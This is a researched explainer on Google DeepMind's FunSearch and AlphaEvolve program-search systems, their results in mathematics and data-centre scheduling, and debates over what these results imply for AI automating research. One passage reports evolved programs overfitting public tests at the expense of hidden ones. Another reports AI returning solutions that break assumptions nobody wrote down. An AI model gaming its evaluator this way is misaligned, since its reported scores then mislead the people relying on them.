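# FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as evidence in forecasts of AI automating science

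## What are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, and what did they find?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are systems from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that search for better computer programs. In each, a large language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to continue a passage) rewrites programs, and the system uses automatic scores to choose which rewrites to keep. Google DeepMind published FunSearch in the journal *Nature* in December 2023 and AlphaEvolve in a white paper in May 2025. Both have produced new results on open problems in mathematics, and AlphaEvolve also produced a scheduling rule that Google uses in its data centres. Forecasters of AI progress cite these results as evidence about how soon AI could automate scientific research, including AI research.

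FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both use evolutionary program search, a loop in which a language model proposes changes to programs, a scorer grades the results, and the best become the starting point for further changes. Computer scientists had evolved programs for decades under the name of genetic programming, but they had to design the possible mutations by hand for each kind of problem. Language models make this unnecessary. They are trained on a great deal of human code, so their changes tend to resemble ones a programmer might try.

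### The search loop

In *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on the newer system, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that the user must supply a starting program and an evaluator to begin a run. Comments in the starting program mark the blocks that the system may change. The program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. The evaluator is a program that people write or choose, and it scores each candidate automatically. For a problem about finding large graphs with some property, for example, the evaluator runs the candidate program, checks that the graph it produces has the property, and returns the size of the graph as the score.

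After that the loop runs by itself, thousands or millions of times:

1. The system draws a few earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, together with their scores and any background that the user has supplied.
2. The language model proposes an edit. In AlphaEvolve this is usually a passage of the existing code plus the text that should replace it.
3. The system applies the edit, and the evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
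4. The database stores the new program with its score, ready for later prompts.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), the *Nature* paper on FunSearch, describes a prompt that contains two earlier versions of the same function, the weaker named "priority_v0" and the stronger "priority_v1", followed by only the heading of a "priority_v2". The model writes the missing body. It receives no training on the problem, and many of its attempts are useless. Because language models tend to produce plausible mistakes, the system discards any program that crashes, runs too long or gives an invalid answer when it is scored.

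The database has to keep programs that are varied as well as good, because a search that breeds only from its current leader soon gets stuck on small variants of it. FunSearch therefore divides its programs among separate populations, or "islands". Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. Within an island it groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, and picks group $i$ with probability

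$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $s_i$ is the group's score and $T$ is a "temperature". A high temperature makes the choice nearly even, and a low one concentrates it on the leaders. FunSearch lowers $T$ steadily as an island fills up and then resets it, so that periods of wide exploration alternate with periods of refinement. Inside a group, shorter programs have better odds. AlphaEvolve's database also uses islands, in combination with another algorithm for preserving variety.

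Sources differ on how much work a person does before the loop starts. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says most of the mathematical experiments took hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who worked over many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring schemes that would steer the system to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible because a first evaluator may take only an afternoon to write, while finding out that it rewards the wrong thing can take far longer.

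### A worked example: scheduling jobs in data centres

Borg, the software that manages Google's data centres, assigns incoming computing jobs to machines. Each job needs some processor capacity (CPUs) and some memory. Careless placement strands resources: a machine runs out of memory while several of its processors sit idle, no further job fits, and the idle processors go to waste. To avoid this, Borg uses a scoring rule to rank the machines that have room for a job. Novikov and colleagues started AlphaEvolve from the rule then in production, and it arrived at this one:

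$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ and $m$ are the shares of the machine's free CPUs and free memory that the job would take. The job goes to the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 CPUs and 8 GB free, so the job would take half of each ($c = 0.5$, $m = 0.5$), and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. Machine B has 4 CPUs and 16 GB free, so $c = 0.5$ and $m = 0.25$, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 2) = −3.25. The job goes to machine A because its score is higher.

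The two fractions at the end of the formula account for most of the score here. Their sum is smallest, at 2, when the job takes equal shares of CPU and memory, and it grows as the shares drift apart. Two such jobs would fill machine A exactly, but on machine B they would use up the processors and leave 8 GB of memory idle. The $c + m$ at the front favours machines with more room overall, so one with 8 CPUs and 16 GB free would score −2.5 and beat both.

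The team evaluated candidate rules in a simulator that replayed historical snapshots of workloads and capacity across Google's fleet, because they couldn't test a long series of rules on live data centres. They then checked the winning rule on recent workloads not used in the search and deployed it across the fleet. Measurements on the live fleet agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025, it had been in production for over a year.

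The rule was easy to adopt for two reasons. It only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but not send a job to a machine without room for it. It is also a few lines of arithmetic that an engineer can read. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a scheduler that used deep reinforcement learning (a neural network that learns by trial and error) partly because it was easier to read and partly because it performed better.

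### What FunSearch found

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, with coordinates that are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points are on a line. Arithmetic here is modulo 3, so 2 + 1 = 0, and three different points are on a line exactly when they add up to zero. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four of them. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, far too many for a computer to try every combination.

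For FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a simple skeleton program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The language model wrote the function that assigns the priorities, starting from one that treated all points alike, and each function was scored by the size of the resulting set. The best function gave a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496, according to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

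FunSearch also improved a bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. If $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set in $n$ dimensions, the capacity is $C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}$, roughly the factor by which the maximum grows with each added dimension. Mathematicians had shown that $C$ lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch looked for "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones, and its first success raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, which they would not have seen without the program. They took the decisive step of restricting the search to sets with that symmetry, a much smaller space, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The total improvement was the largest in 20 years, and it closed about 0.4% of the gap to the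 upper bound.

*X-evolve* (2025), which describes another language-model search system, reports a better capacity bound of 2.2203. FunSearch's 512-point cap set was still the record in eight dimensions in November 2026. That month, Holden (2026) constructed a nine-dimensional cap set of 1,104 points, up from 1,082, in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*. Two of the new set's three layers are copies of FunSearch's set, up to a change of coordinates.

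FunSearch also produced rules for online bin packing, the task of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins as possible when each must be placed on arrival. A standard rule, "best fit", puts each item in the fullest bin that can still take it. FunSearch started from best fit and found rules that do this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin where the item leaves a useful amount of space. Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. FunSearch beat best fit on all four standard test sets, by the widest margin on the one with the most items, where best fit scored 4.94% and FunSearch 2.47%. On 100,000 items with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling loads, best fit scored 3.79% and FunSearch 0.03%. These gains are specific to the kinds of load on which the rules evolved. *An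 In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) reports that the rules fail to generalise when the problem's parameters change.

According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, FunSearch suits problems that have an efficient evaluator, a score that shows how much better one candidate is than another, and a skeleton, written by the user, that isolates the part to evolve. A pass-or-fail result would not show the search which failed candidates were closer to succeeding. Finding proofs of theorems did not meet these conditions because it was unclear how to give attempts a sufficiently informative score. MAX-SAT, which asks for a way to satisfy as many logical clauses as possible, fits well because the score is the number of clauses satisfied.

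### What AlphaEvolve found in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. The goal in each was to find an object, such as a packing or a function, that scores better than all known examples on some numerical measure. AlphaEvolve matched the best known object in about 75% of cases, and in many of those the known object is probably the best possible. It found a better one in about 20% of cases. The external mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems that led to new results and advised on how to formulate them for the system.

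In many of these experiments, the system evolved a program to search for the object, and it seldom wrote down the object itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. Early programs made large gains from a random start, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments.

The 20% counts improvements of very different sizes equally. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős about the overlap between two sets of numbers, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. On a problem about packing hexagons into a larger hexagon, it reduced the outer hexagon's side length from 4.000 to 3.942.

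The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions and unknown in 11, but a proposed arrangement is easy to check by comparing every pair of spheres. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that a mathematician had set that record of 592 in 2022, after the figure had stood at 582 for about 40 years. Their platform, EinsteinArena, lets AI agents from different developers post solutions and borrow from one another. By May 2026, agents on the platform had raised the figure to 604.

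The result that drew the most attention is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Matrix multiplication underlies computer graphics and machine learning. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications for matrices of this size. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years nobody found a method that took fewer, worked for ordinary numbers, and could be applied recursively to larger matrices. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had reached 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2.

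Any matrix multiplication method of this type corresponds to a way of breaking up a three-dimensional array, called a tensor, into simple pieces, and the number of pieces equals the number of multiplications. The team gave AlphaEvolve a standard optimisation program for finding such pieces, and AlphaEvolve rewrote it. Over 15 successive mutations, AlphaEvolve added random noise to encourage exploration and changed the program's objective to push the entries in the pieces towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and recorded the fewest pieces it found and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded the entries, so that any solution it accepted was exact. The same approach lowered the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes.

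Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, because the method is applied recursively. A method with 49 multiplications can multiply large $n$ by $n$ matrices in a number of operations proportional to about $n^{2.807}$, and one with 48 lowers the exponent to about 2.793. Mathematicians soon improved the 48-multiplication method. Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, transformed a complex-number version into one that needs only fractions. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, report reducing the additions and other minor operations from 315 to 204. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still lists finding a 47-multiplication method for ordinary numbers as an unsolved problem.

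### How the two systems differ

Novikov and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve with its predecessor point by point:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | a single function | an entire code file |
| Length of evolved code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
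| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a larger language model | no benefit | better results |
| Content of the prompt | earlier programs only | earlier programs, background and feedback |
| Goals | one score | several scores at once |

The effect of a larger model matters most for forecasting. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regarded FunSearch's model as little more than a source of varied, grammatical programs with an occasional interesting idea. They chose a fast model over a better one and relied on a large number of samples and the evaluator to find good programs. AlphaEvolve's results do depend on the quality of the model. When Novikov and colleagues reran the matrix multiplication search with only a small model, instead of the usual mixture of Gemini 2.0 Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, the results were clearly worse. Removing the evolution and giving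 the model the same starting program every time also made them worse. So the evolutionary loop adds to what the model can do without it, and a better model makes the loop more productive, at least across the range the team tried.

Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one and reports that it matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

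### Three inferences from the results

People have drawn three larger conclusions from this record. The first is that AI can do original research. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a result better than any known one must be a real discovery, because it cannot have come from the model's training data.

Another claim is that AI is already improving itself. Besides finding the scheduling rule, AlphaEvolve sped up a program that Google uses to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, predicts that the next breakthroughs will come from algorithms that can "learn, evolve and optimize themselves".

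The boldest conclusion is that the automation of science is near. If one loop can improve matrix multiplication, sphere arrangements and data centres with little change, wider automation might need only better models and more problems to work on. In its 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind named materials science and drug discovery as fields that AlphaEvolve could transform, although the system can work only where someone can supply an evaluator.

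## Do their discoveries show that AI can do original research?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve each used a language model to reach results that nobody had written down. They look like counterexamples to the common view that language models can only repeat or rearrange what people have already written. Whether this amounts to original research depends on how the term is defined and how much of the work the model did.

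### The argument from novelty

When Google DeepMind released FunSearch in December 2023, Pushmeet Kohli, its vice president of research, told *Technology Review* that the solution was "not in the training data—it wasn't even known". He told *Nature*'s news service that nobody had previously shown that a system based on a language model could "go beyond what was known by mathematicians and computer scientists". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, quotes both remarks in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) and disputes their importance.

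AlphaEvolve's release in May 2025 drew similar statements. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, Mario Krenn, a Max Planck researcher whose group works on artificial scientists, called AlphaEvolve "the first successful demonstration of new discoveries based on general-purpose LLMs" (large language models). Kohli (2026) went further in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*. He presents AlphaEvolve as a hint of what mathematical research will become, and writes that AI is moving from helping with science to a stage where it "begins to do science".

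The argument behind these statements seems sound, though its scope is limited. The results beat everything on record, so the systems cannot have copied them from training text, and a language model that could only recite that text would not have produced the programs behind them. Anyone with a computer can check the results. The problems had not been neglected either, since mathematicians had improved the lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions as recently as 2022.

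Novelty alone is easy to achieve. If a computer multiplies two random 50-digit numbers, the product is almost certainly a number nobody has written down. The discoveries are impressive because they are better than what experts had found, and they came from whole systems rather than from language models alone. FunSearch's language model wrote only functions for ranking points, not cap sets themselves, and those functions ran inside a skeleton program written by people.

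FunSearch's model saw only earlier versions of one function, never the larger program. Davis argues that if an AI of superhuman mathematical ability replaced the model, it would have no opportunity to use that ability, because nobody would ask it a mathematical question. He infers that FunSearch's success indicates nothing about its model's knowledge of mathematics or its ability to reason. This argument is weaker against AlphaEvolve, whose prompts can describe the problem and whose results improve with a better model.

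### Was it exhaustive search?

Cole Wyeth, a sceptic of language models, revised his view when AlphaEvolve came out. He had been asking why language models had produced no novel insights, and people often replied that nobody was letting them run for long enough. Google DeepMind had apparently done so, and it worked better than he expected. Wyeth wrote on the forum LessWrong that he was now much less certain about the limits of language models and "less prepared to dismiss very short timelines", meaning forecasts that put transformative AI only a few years away. But he also found the problems, such as arranging spheres, "somewhat exhaustive search flavored", and he couldn't tell how much insight the model had added to the computing power used to try possibilities.

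These problems, even the eight-dimensional cap set problem, have far too many possible combinations to check every one, so something must have guided the search towards good candidates. To test how much of that guidance came from the language model, FunSearch's developers replaced the model with handwritten mutations and left the rest of the system unchanged. The task was to build a large admissible set, the kind of recipe that FunSearch used to improve the bound on cap sets.

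Davis obtained the exact figures for FunSearch's best run from one of the developers. The run started 1,161 points below the best possible score. It was 468 points below after 840 calls to the language model, 75 below after 88,548 calls, and reached the best possible score after 1,732,100. The version without a language model generated more than a million variants before it got within 800 points of that score, although by 1.5 million it had done better than the developers expected.

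With the language model, the search reached a fairly good program in about a thousandth of the attempts. The remaining 75 points took another 1.6 million calls, and Wyeth's description fits that stretch much better than the beginning of the run. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples instead of millions, which Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls a remarkable and unexpected improvement. However, the search programs that AlphaEvolve evolves do part of the brute-force work, and each can run for many minutes.

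### Does success at some research imply success at research in general?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of AI, holds roughly the view that AlphaEvolve may search very cleverly but is still far from doing what most researchers do. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a LessWrong dialogue with Abram Demski, he argues against confidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within ten years. AGI is AI with something like the full range of human intellectual ability.

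A commenter on the dialogue was surprised that neither man had mentioned AlphaEvolve, which had found solutions that no human was known to have proposed. This seemed to the commenter to settle whether gradual improvements to language models could lead to AGI. A sceptic asked whether any of the improvements came from something other than "chewing through bits of algebraicness", apparently meaning working through many combinations of operations that people already understand. The commenter didn't think so. The sceptic concluded that opening up a new field to this kind of work "does weakly indicate something, but it's a very fuzzy signal". He thought a system that originated mathematical concepts would be a fairly strong sign of general intelligence.

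The sceptic was almost certainly Benson-Tilsen. The sceptic's replies use the dialogue's unusual vocabulary and explain his position by quoting Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. Another participant, who disagrees with him about how far language models can go, also found AlphaEvolve unsurprising and thought it gave no clear evidence for either side.

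Benson-Tilsen says a person originates an idea, or has it in an "originary" way, when it arises in that person rather than being copied from someone else. He thinks children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is, and later attach the word to the concept. An originary idea may therefore already be known to everyone else, but a novel idea has to be originary.

By that definition AlphaEvolve would pass the test if its discoveries counted as novel ideas, so his position depends on a distinction between a new idea and a new object. The matrix multiplication result shows why someone might draw that distinction. The method with 48 multiplications is certainly a new object, but most of the techniques in the evolved program that found it are familiar in machine learning. Besides the random noise and the push towards whole and half numbers, the program used a different standard optimiser and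 a threshold that rises and falls in cycles. Novikov and colleagues nevertheless credit AlphaEvolve with several original ideas in this program. A combination of familiar tools that succeeds where specialists' programs had failed is arguably an original idea, and much human research consists of such combinations.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that a few useful examples of research by AI don't show that AI will soon do the rest, because most members of a category are not its most powerful or most general members. He gives the example of a mistaken inference from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games through self-play, which means learning by competing against itself. Some people reasoned that evolution had also produced human intelligence through a kind of self-play, and that AI was therefore most of the way there. The "self-play" of evolution, or of children, has a far richer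 structure than a program playing Go against its own copy. Similarly, finding a tighter packing of hexagons and founding a new branch of mathematics are both mathematical research, but a system might do the first for years without getting any closer to the second.

This is a sound warning against arguing from a label, but it can't settle how general AlphaEvolve is, because it applies equally to people. Colleagues can't observe a scientist's general research ability directly, so they infer it from particular successes, and the inference gets stronger as the successes become more varied. AlphaEvolve's successes range in subject from number theory to data-centre scheduling, but the kind of work they required is much less varied, since each is an object or a program that scores higher on a measure fixed beforehand. They therefore support a general ability to improve scores, but give little support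 for abilities the work didn't require.

The argument also has a weakness as a guide to forecasting, because someone can use it to discount each new success in turn. When another commenter later asked whether AI solutions to open Erdős problems had changed his mind, Benson-Tilsen answered "Very little / hard to evaluate". He said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began to take many concepts directly from models' reasoning and build theories on them, but added that interesting new concepts might turn out to be another category with easy members. A forecaster who accepts his argument should decide in advance which mixture of successes would count as strong evidence, since otherwise no run of successes could change the forecast.

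Replying to Benson-Tilsen in the dialogue, Demski agreed that the language models of the time did poorly on novel tasks. But he suggested that they might approach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. Such a system would surpass human experts at many questions, and might be dangerous, even if it lacked the creativity that Benson-Tilsen has in mind. A reader objected that the deductive closure of the axioms of set theory contains every theorem provable from them, and the reply was that the idea did need a limit on computation. That exchange weakens the complaint that AlphaEvolve "only" recombines known techniques, because there is no obvious limit to what recombination can produce in mathematics. The practical limit is how quickly a system can find the few combinations worth having, and forecasters need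 success rates and costs to estimate that.

### The missing denominators

Google DeepMind published neither for most of its mathematical experiments, as Davis complained in his June 2025 review of AlphaEvolve. But he also admired much of the work. FunSearch had worked on four problems, and he had thought it might go no further, as had happened with AlphaTensor. AlphaEvolve's longer list of problems clearly resolved that worry, and the gains in Google's own computing impressed him.

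But he considered the range of problems "remarkably narrow". AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution to 13 mathematical problems, of which seven were in elementary geometry, five in real analysis and one in combinatorics. He objected to a *Nature* headline that called the system a "general-purpose" AI for science, and said he saw no evidence that it would be useful for science outside mathematics. Simon Frieder, a mathematician at Oxford, made a similar but milder point, telling Scientific American that he expected people to apply AlphaEvolve only to the "narrow slice" of tasks that they can present as problems to solve through code.

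Later work has resolved some of the early doubts about AlphaEvolve. Davis questioned the practical value of the 48-multiplication method because it used complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes several ordinary multiplications. Dumas and Pernet have since found a version that needs only fractions. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, wanted to stay sceptical until a broader community had tested the system. Independent groups have now built similar systems that match several of its results, and Google sells access to AlphaEvolve.

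Davis's requests for information still matter to anyone forecasting from the results. The team tried more than 50 problems but published the statements of only the 13 that AlphaEvolve improved, leaving out the rest "to avoid clutter". Davis asked, for example, whether the team had tried the kissing problem only in 11 dimensions, where the gap between the best known arrangement and the proven upper limit is especially large, or in others too. He also asked how many hours people had spent, how many attempts they had made with different settings, and how much computing power they had used, for both the failures and the successes.

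Even the number of cases is unclear. If 13 problems are about 20% of the total, the total is about 65. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in another 75%, which leaves about three cases where it presumably fell short. The team may have counted different versions of a problem separately, which would change these figures.

A forecaster needs these denominators because the same 13 successes can support very different predictions. If the team had picked the 65 problems without knowing which were easy to improve, a person with a similar problem could expect an improvement about one time in five. The chance on a new problem would be much lower if experts had chosen problems whose records looked weak, or if the team had dropped several hundred others without reporting them. Mathematicians did suggest most of the problems that led to new results, and they probably had some sense of where progress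 was likely.

The forecast also depends on how much human effort each improvement takes. If it takes an afternoon of someone's time, a laboratory could work through thousands of problems a year and would mainly need more computers. If it takes an expert several months, the number of experts limits the number of discoveries, and buying more computers won't help much. It is also unclear whether older optimisation software, given the same computing resources and expert attention, would have found the same objects.

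FunSearch's developers published one success rate, with 4 of 140 runs reaching the 512-point cap set. Knowing the number of attempts can change how a result looks. But Davis noted in his first review that the FunSearch paper did not disclose which other problems the team had tried.

Counting discoveries across a whole field avoids the problem of selected successes. The AI evaluation organisation METR gathered all the data it could find on the rate of discovery for *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security vulnerabilities and some acceleration in mathematical results, but no dramatic acceleration in optimisations. Most of AlphaEvolve's discoveries are optimisations. If systems like it had made such discoveries easy and plentiful by August 2026, the public record should have begun to show it. However, METR calls its observations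 very loose, and AI companies may well keep useful optimisations secret.

### What the model, the search and the people contributed

Researchers can tell more precisely which parts of a system deserve credit by removing one at a time and measuring what is lost, a procedure called ablation. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's results got worse when they removed the evolution, the larger model, or the background information in the prompts. So the results depend on both the model's quality and the contents of its prompts, which come partly from the search and partly from the user. The tests can't assign each part a share of the credit, because the parts work together. A strong model makes better use of a good prompt, and a good selection of earlier programs makes a better prompt.

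*DeltaEvolve* (2026) examines what the search contributes by comparing the standard loop with two altered versions. One shows the language model the best earlier programs but hides their scores, and the other shows the scores but picks the programs at random. Performance collapsed with random programs, while hiding the scores mattered much less. The model apparently learns more from good examples than from scores, so the evaluator is useful mainly for selecting which examples the model sees.

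Other evidence suggests that the search can be very simple. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tests two plain methods on mathematical bounds, the design of AI agents, rules for combinatorial problems and machine-learning competitions. One method repeatedly asks the model to solve the problem from scratch. The other shows it a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. With equal budgets, at least one of the two matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system in every setting. This is hard to reconcile with the collapse that *DeltaEvolve* reports for randomly chosen programs, and whether simple search is enough may depend on the task.

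*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that these plain methods never match AlphaEvolve's own scores and do worse on the three domains it examines. Both findings can be true, because plain sampling may equal the published copies of AlphaEvolve on a small budget and still fall short of what Google achieved with its own models and an undisclosed amount of computing. Without the figures that Davis asked for, nobody outside Google can tell whether better evolution, better models or a bigger budget explains the difference.

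*Simple Baselines* also reports that, on the mathematical problems, simple and elaborate methods found about equally good bounds, while changing the search space (the set of programs or objects that a search can reach) led to better bounds for both. This shifts some credit towards people, because whoever formulates the problem limits what any search can find. For example, the largest gain in FunSearch's cap set bound came after the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed a symmetry in an evolved program and restricted the search to match. Davis gives Ellenberg "99.99%" of the credit for that step, which seems too generous, since Ellenberg found the symmetry by reading a program that FunSearch had written.

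People contributed to AlphaEvolve's results in similar ways. For some sizes of matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues improved the results further by putting their own ideas into the starting program. The 48-multiplication method came from a simple starting program, so the model and the search deserve more of the credit for it.

Some of the ideas also come from the scientific literature. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that adds outside research to the evolutionary loop. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, evolution that relied on the model's internal knowledge raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797, while evolution with research raised it to 0.815. On a circle-packing task, both versions made most of the possible progress, but the one with research did better (2.981 against 2.735). These results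 suggest that a language model's own ideas can run out quickly. They don't count against its originality, since human scientists depend on the literature too.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how these systems work. It covers 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four AlphaEvolve-like systems and five language models on 16 tasks, six from mathematics and ten from programming contests. A language model sorted every change to a program into nine types, and its labels agreed well with those of people who checked a sample.

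The changes most often adjusted numerical settings, but other kinds were more likely to help. A change to the program's overall design had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score, and one that added an outside software library had 3.58 times the odds. The library figure rests on only 104 cases, and the labelling was least reliable for this type of change, but it makes sense that using tools written by skilled programmers would help. The systems also restored code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added to a program were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

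Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the improvement came from tuning alone. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and searched for better numerical settings with Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method, using only 24 trials per program. This raised the scores of 22 of them. For 15 of the programs, they could also compare the result with the best score of the whole run, and tuning equalled or beat that score in 13. In one task, the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Evolution reached 0.521 in 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the middle of the run gave 0.886.

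This counts against crediting the language model with the later gains in these mathematical runs, since ordinary software could have made them with fewer resources. The model still deserves credit for the structure of the program being tuned, which Bayesian optimisation cannot invent. The runs were far shorter than AlphaEvolve's, and none used AlphaEvolve itself, so the share of the gains that came from tuning may be different for Google's published discoveries.

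Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether breakthroughs were due to luck. For 36 programs that had set a new best score, they gave a language model the original prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically got 76% of the original score. This doesn't show that the prompt and the model together reliably produce improvements, because the 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the improvement. A new program that only matched its parent might also get 76%, and in one of the cases they describe, the model did fall back on the parent program.

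In the programming contests, a higher score sometimes didn't mean a better program. The systems had access to their scores on public tests, and Pelleriti and colleagues later scored the programs on hidden ones. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, improving on the public tests at the expense of the hidden ones. Overfitting doesn't affect a result like the 593 spheres, where the score is what mathematicians want to know, but it can affect any use of evolutionary program search in which the evaluator only approximates the real goal.

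### Original results and original questions

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have done original research in one ordinary sense of the term, because they found correct and valuable results that nobody knew before. They did so on well-posed problems, for which people had fixed the goal and the test of success in advance, and the language model was one indispensable part of each system. The comparison with handwritten mutations and the tests with smaller models show that the language model contributed more than random variation. This evidence is enough to reject the belief that language models can only repeat their training data, even without the AI proofs of 2026.

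Research in a fuller, open-ended sense includes choosing the question, the method and the standard of success. AlphaEvolve made some choices of method when it redesigned its search programs, but people always supplied the question and the standard. As *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* explains, the user writes the problem statement and supplies a scoring function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. Because AlphaEvolve never had to choose a question, its record provides almost no evidence of how well it would do so, and another hundred improved packings would not change this.

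Kohli acknowledges the gap in an essay but expects AI to close it. The essay reports that scientists who work with AI systems that generate hypotheses now face a "specification problem". Unless they state a problem extremely precisely, the AI tends to return a solution that breaks an assumption they hadn't thought to write down. Scientists notice because they know what they wanted. An AI doing open-ended research would have to make that judgement itself.

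## Is AlphaEvolve an AI that speeds up its own development?

AlphaEvolve has sped up its own development in a limited sense, by speeding up part of the process that trains the Gemini models it runs on. But this cut Gemini's training time by only 1% and did almost nothing to make further gains easier. Much stronger evidence that AI accelerates AI development appeared in 2026, most of it about coding agents, which are language models that write and run software for hours with little supervision.

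### What AlphaEvolve improved

Training a language model consists largely of multiplying big matrices. The program that does this on the chip, called a kernel, splits each multiplication into blocks called tiles. With very small tiles, the chip wastes time moving data in and out of memory, while very large tiles don't fit in its fast memory. The best size depends on the dimensions of the matrices, the design of the chip, and the other operations that run with the multiplication.

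Google's engineers could choose tile sizes by running a program that tried many of them, but they had to repeat this whenever the matrices changed shape, which interrupted research. They could also write a general rule by hand, but that took months. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write the rule instead. They collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users needed, gave half of them to the search, and held back the other half to test whether the rule worked on new shapes. The evaluator ran the kernel with each candidate rule on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and timed it. A bad rule could only make the kernel slower, because tile size doesn't change what the kernel computes.

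The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and it reduced Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Google put the rule into production. The search took days of automated experiments, whereas engineers had previously needed several months. The kernel does the same mathematical operation as before but divides it into better-sized pieces. Commentators have confused this result with AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, which is unrelated.

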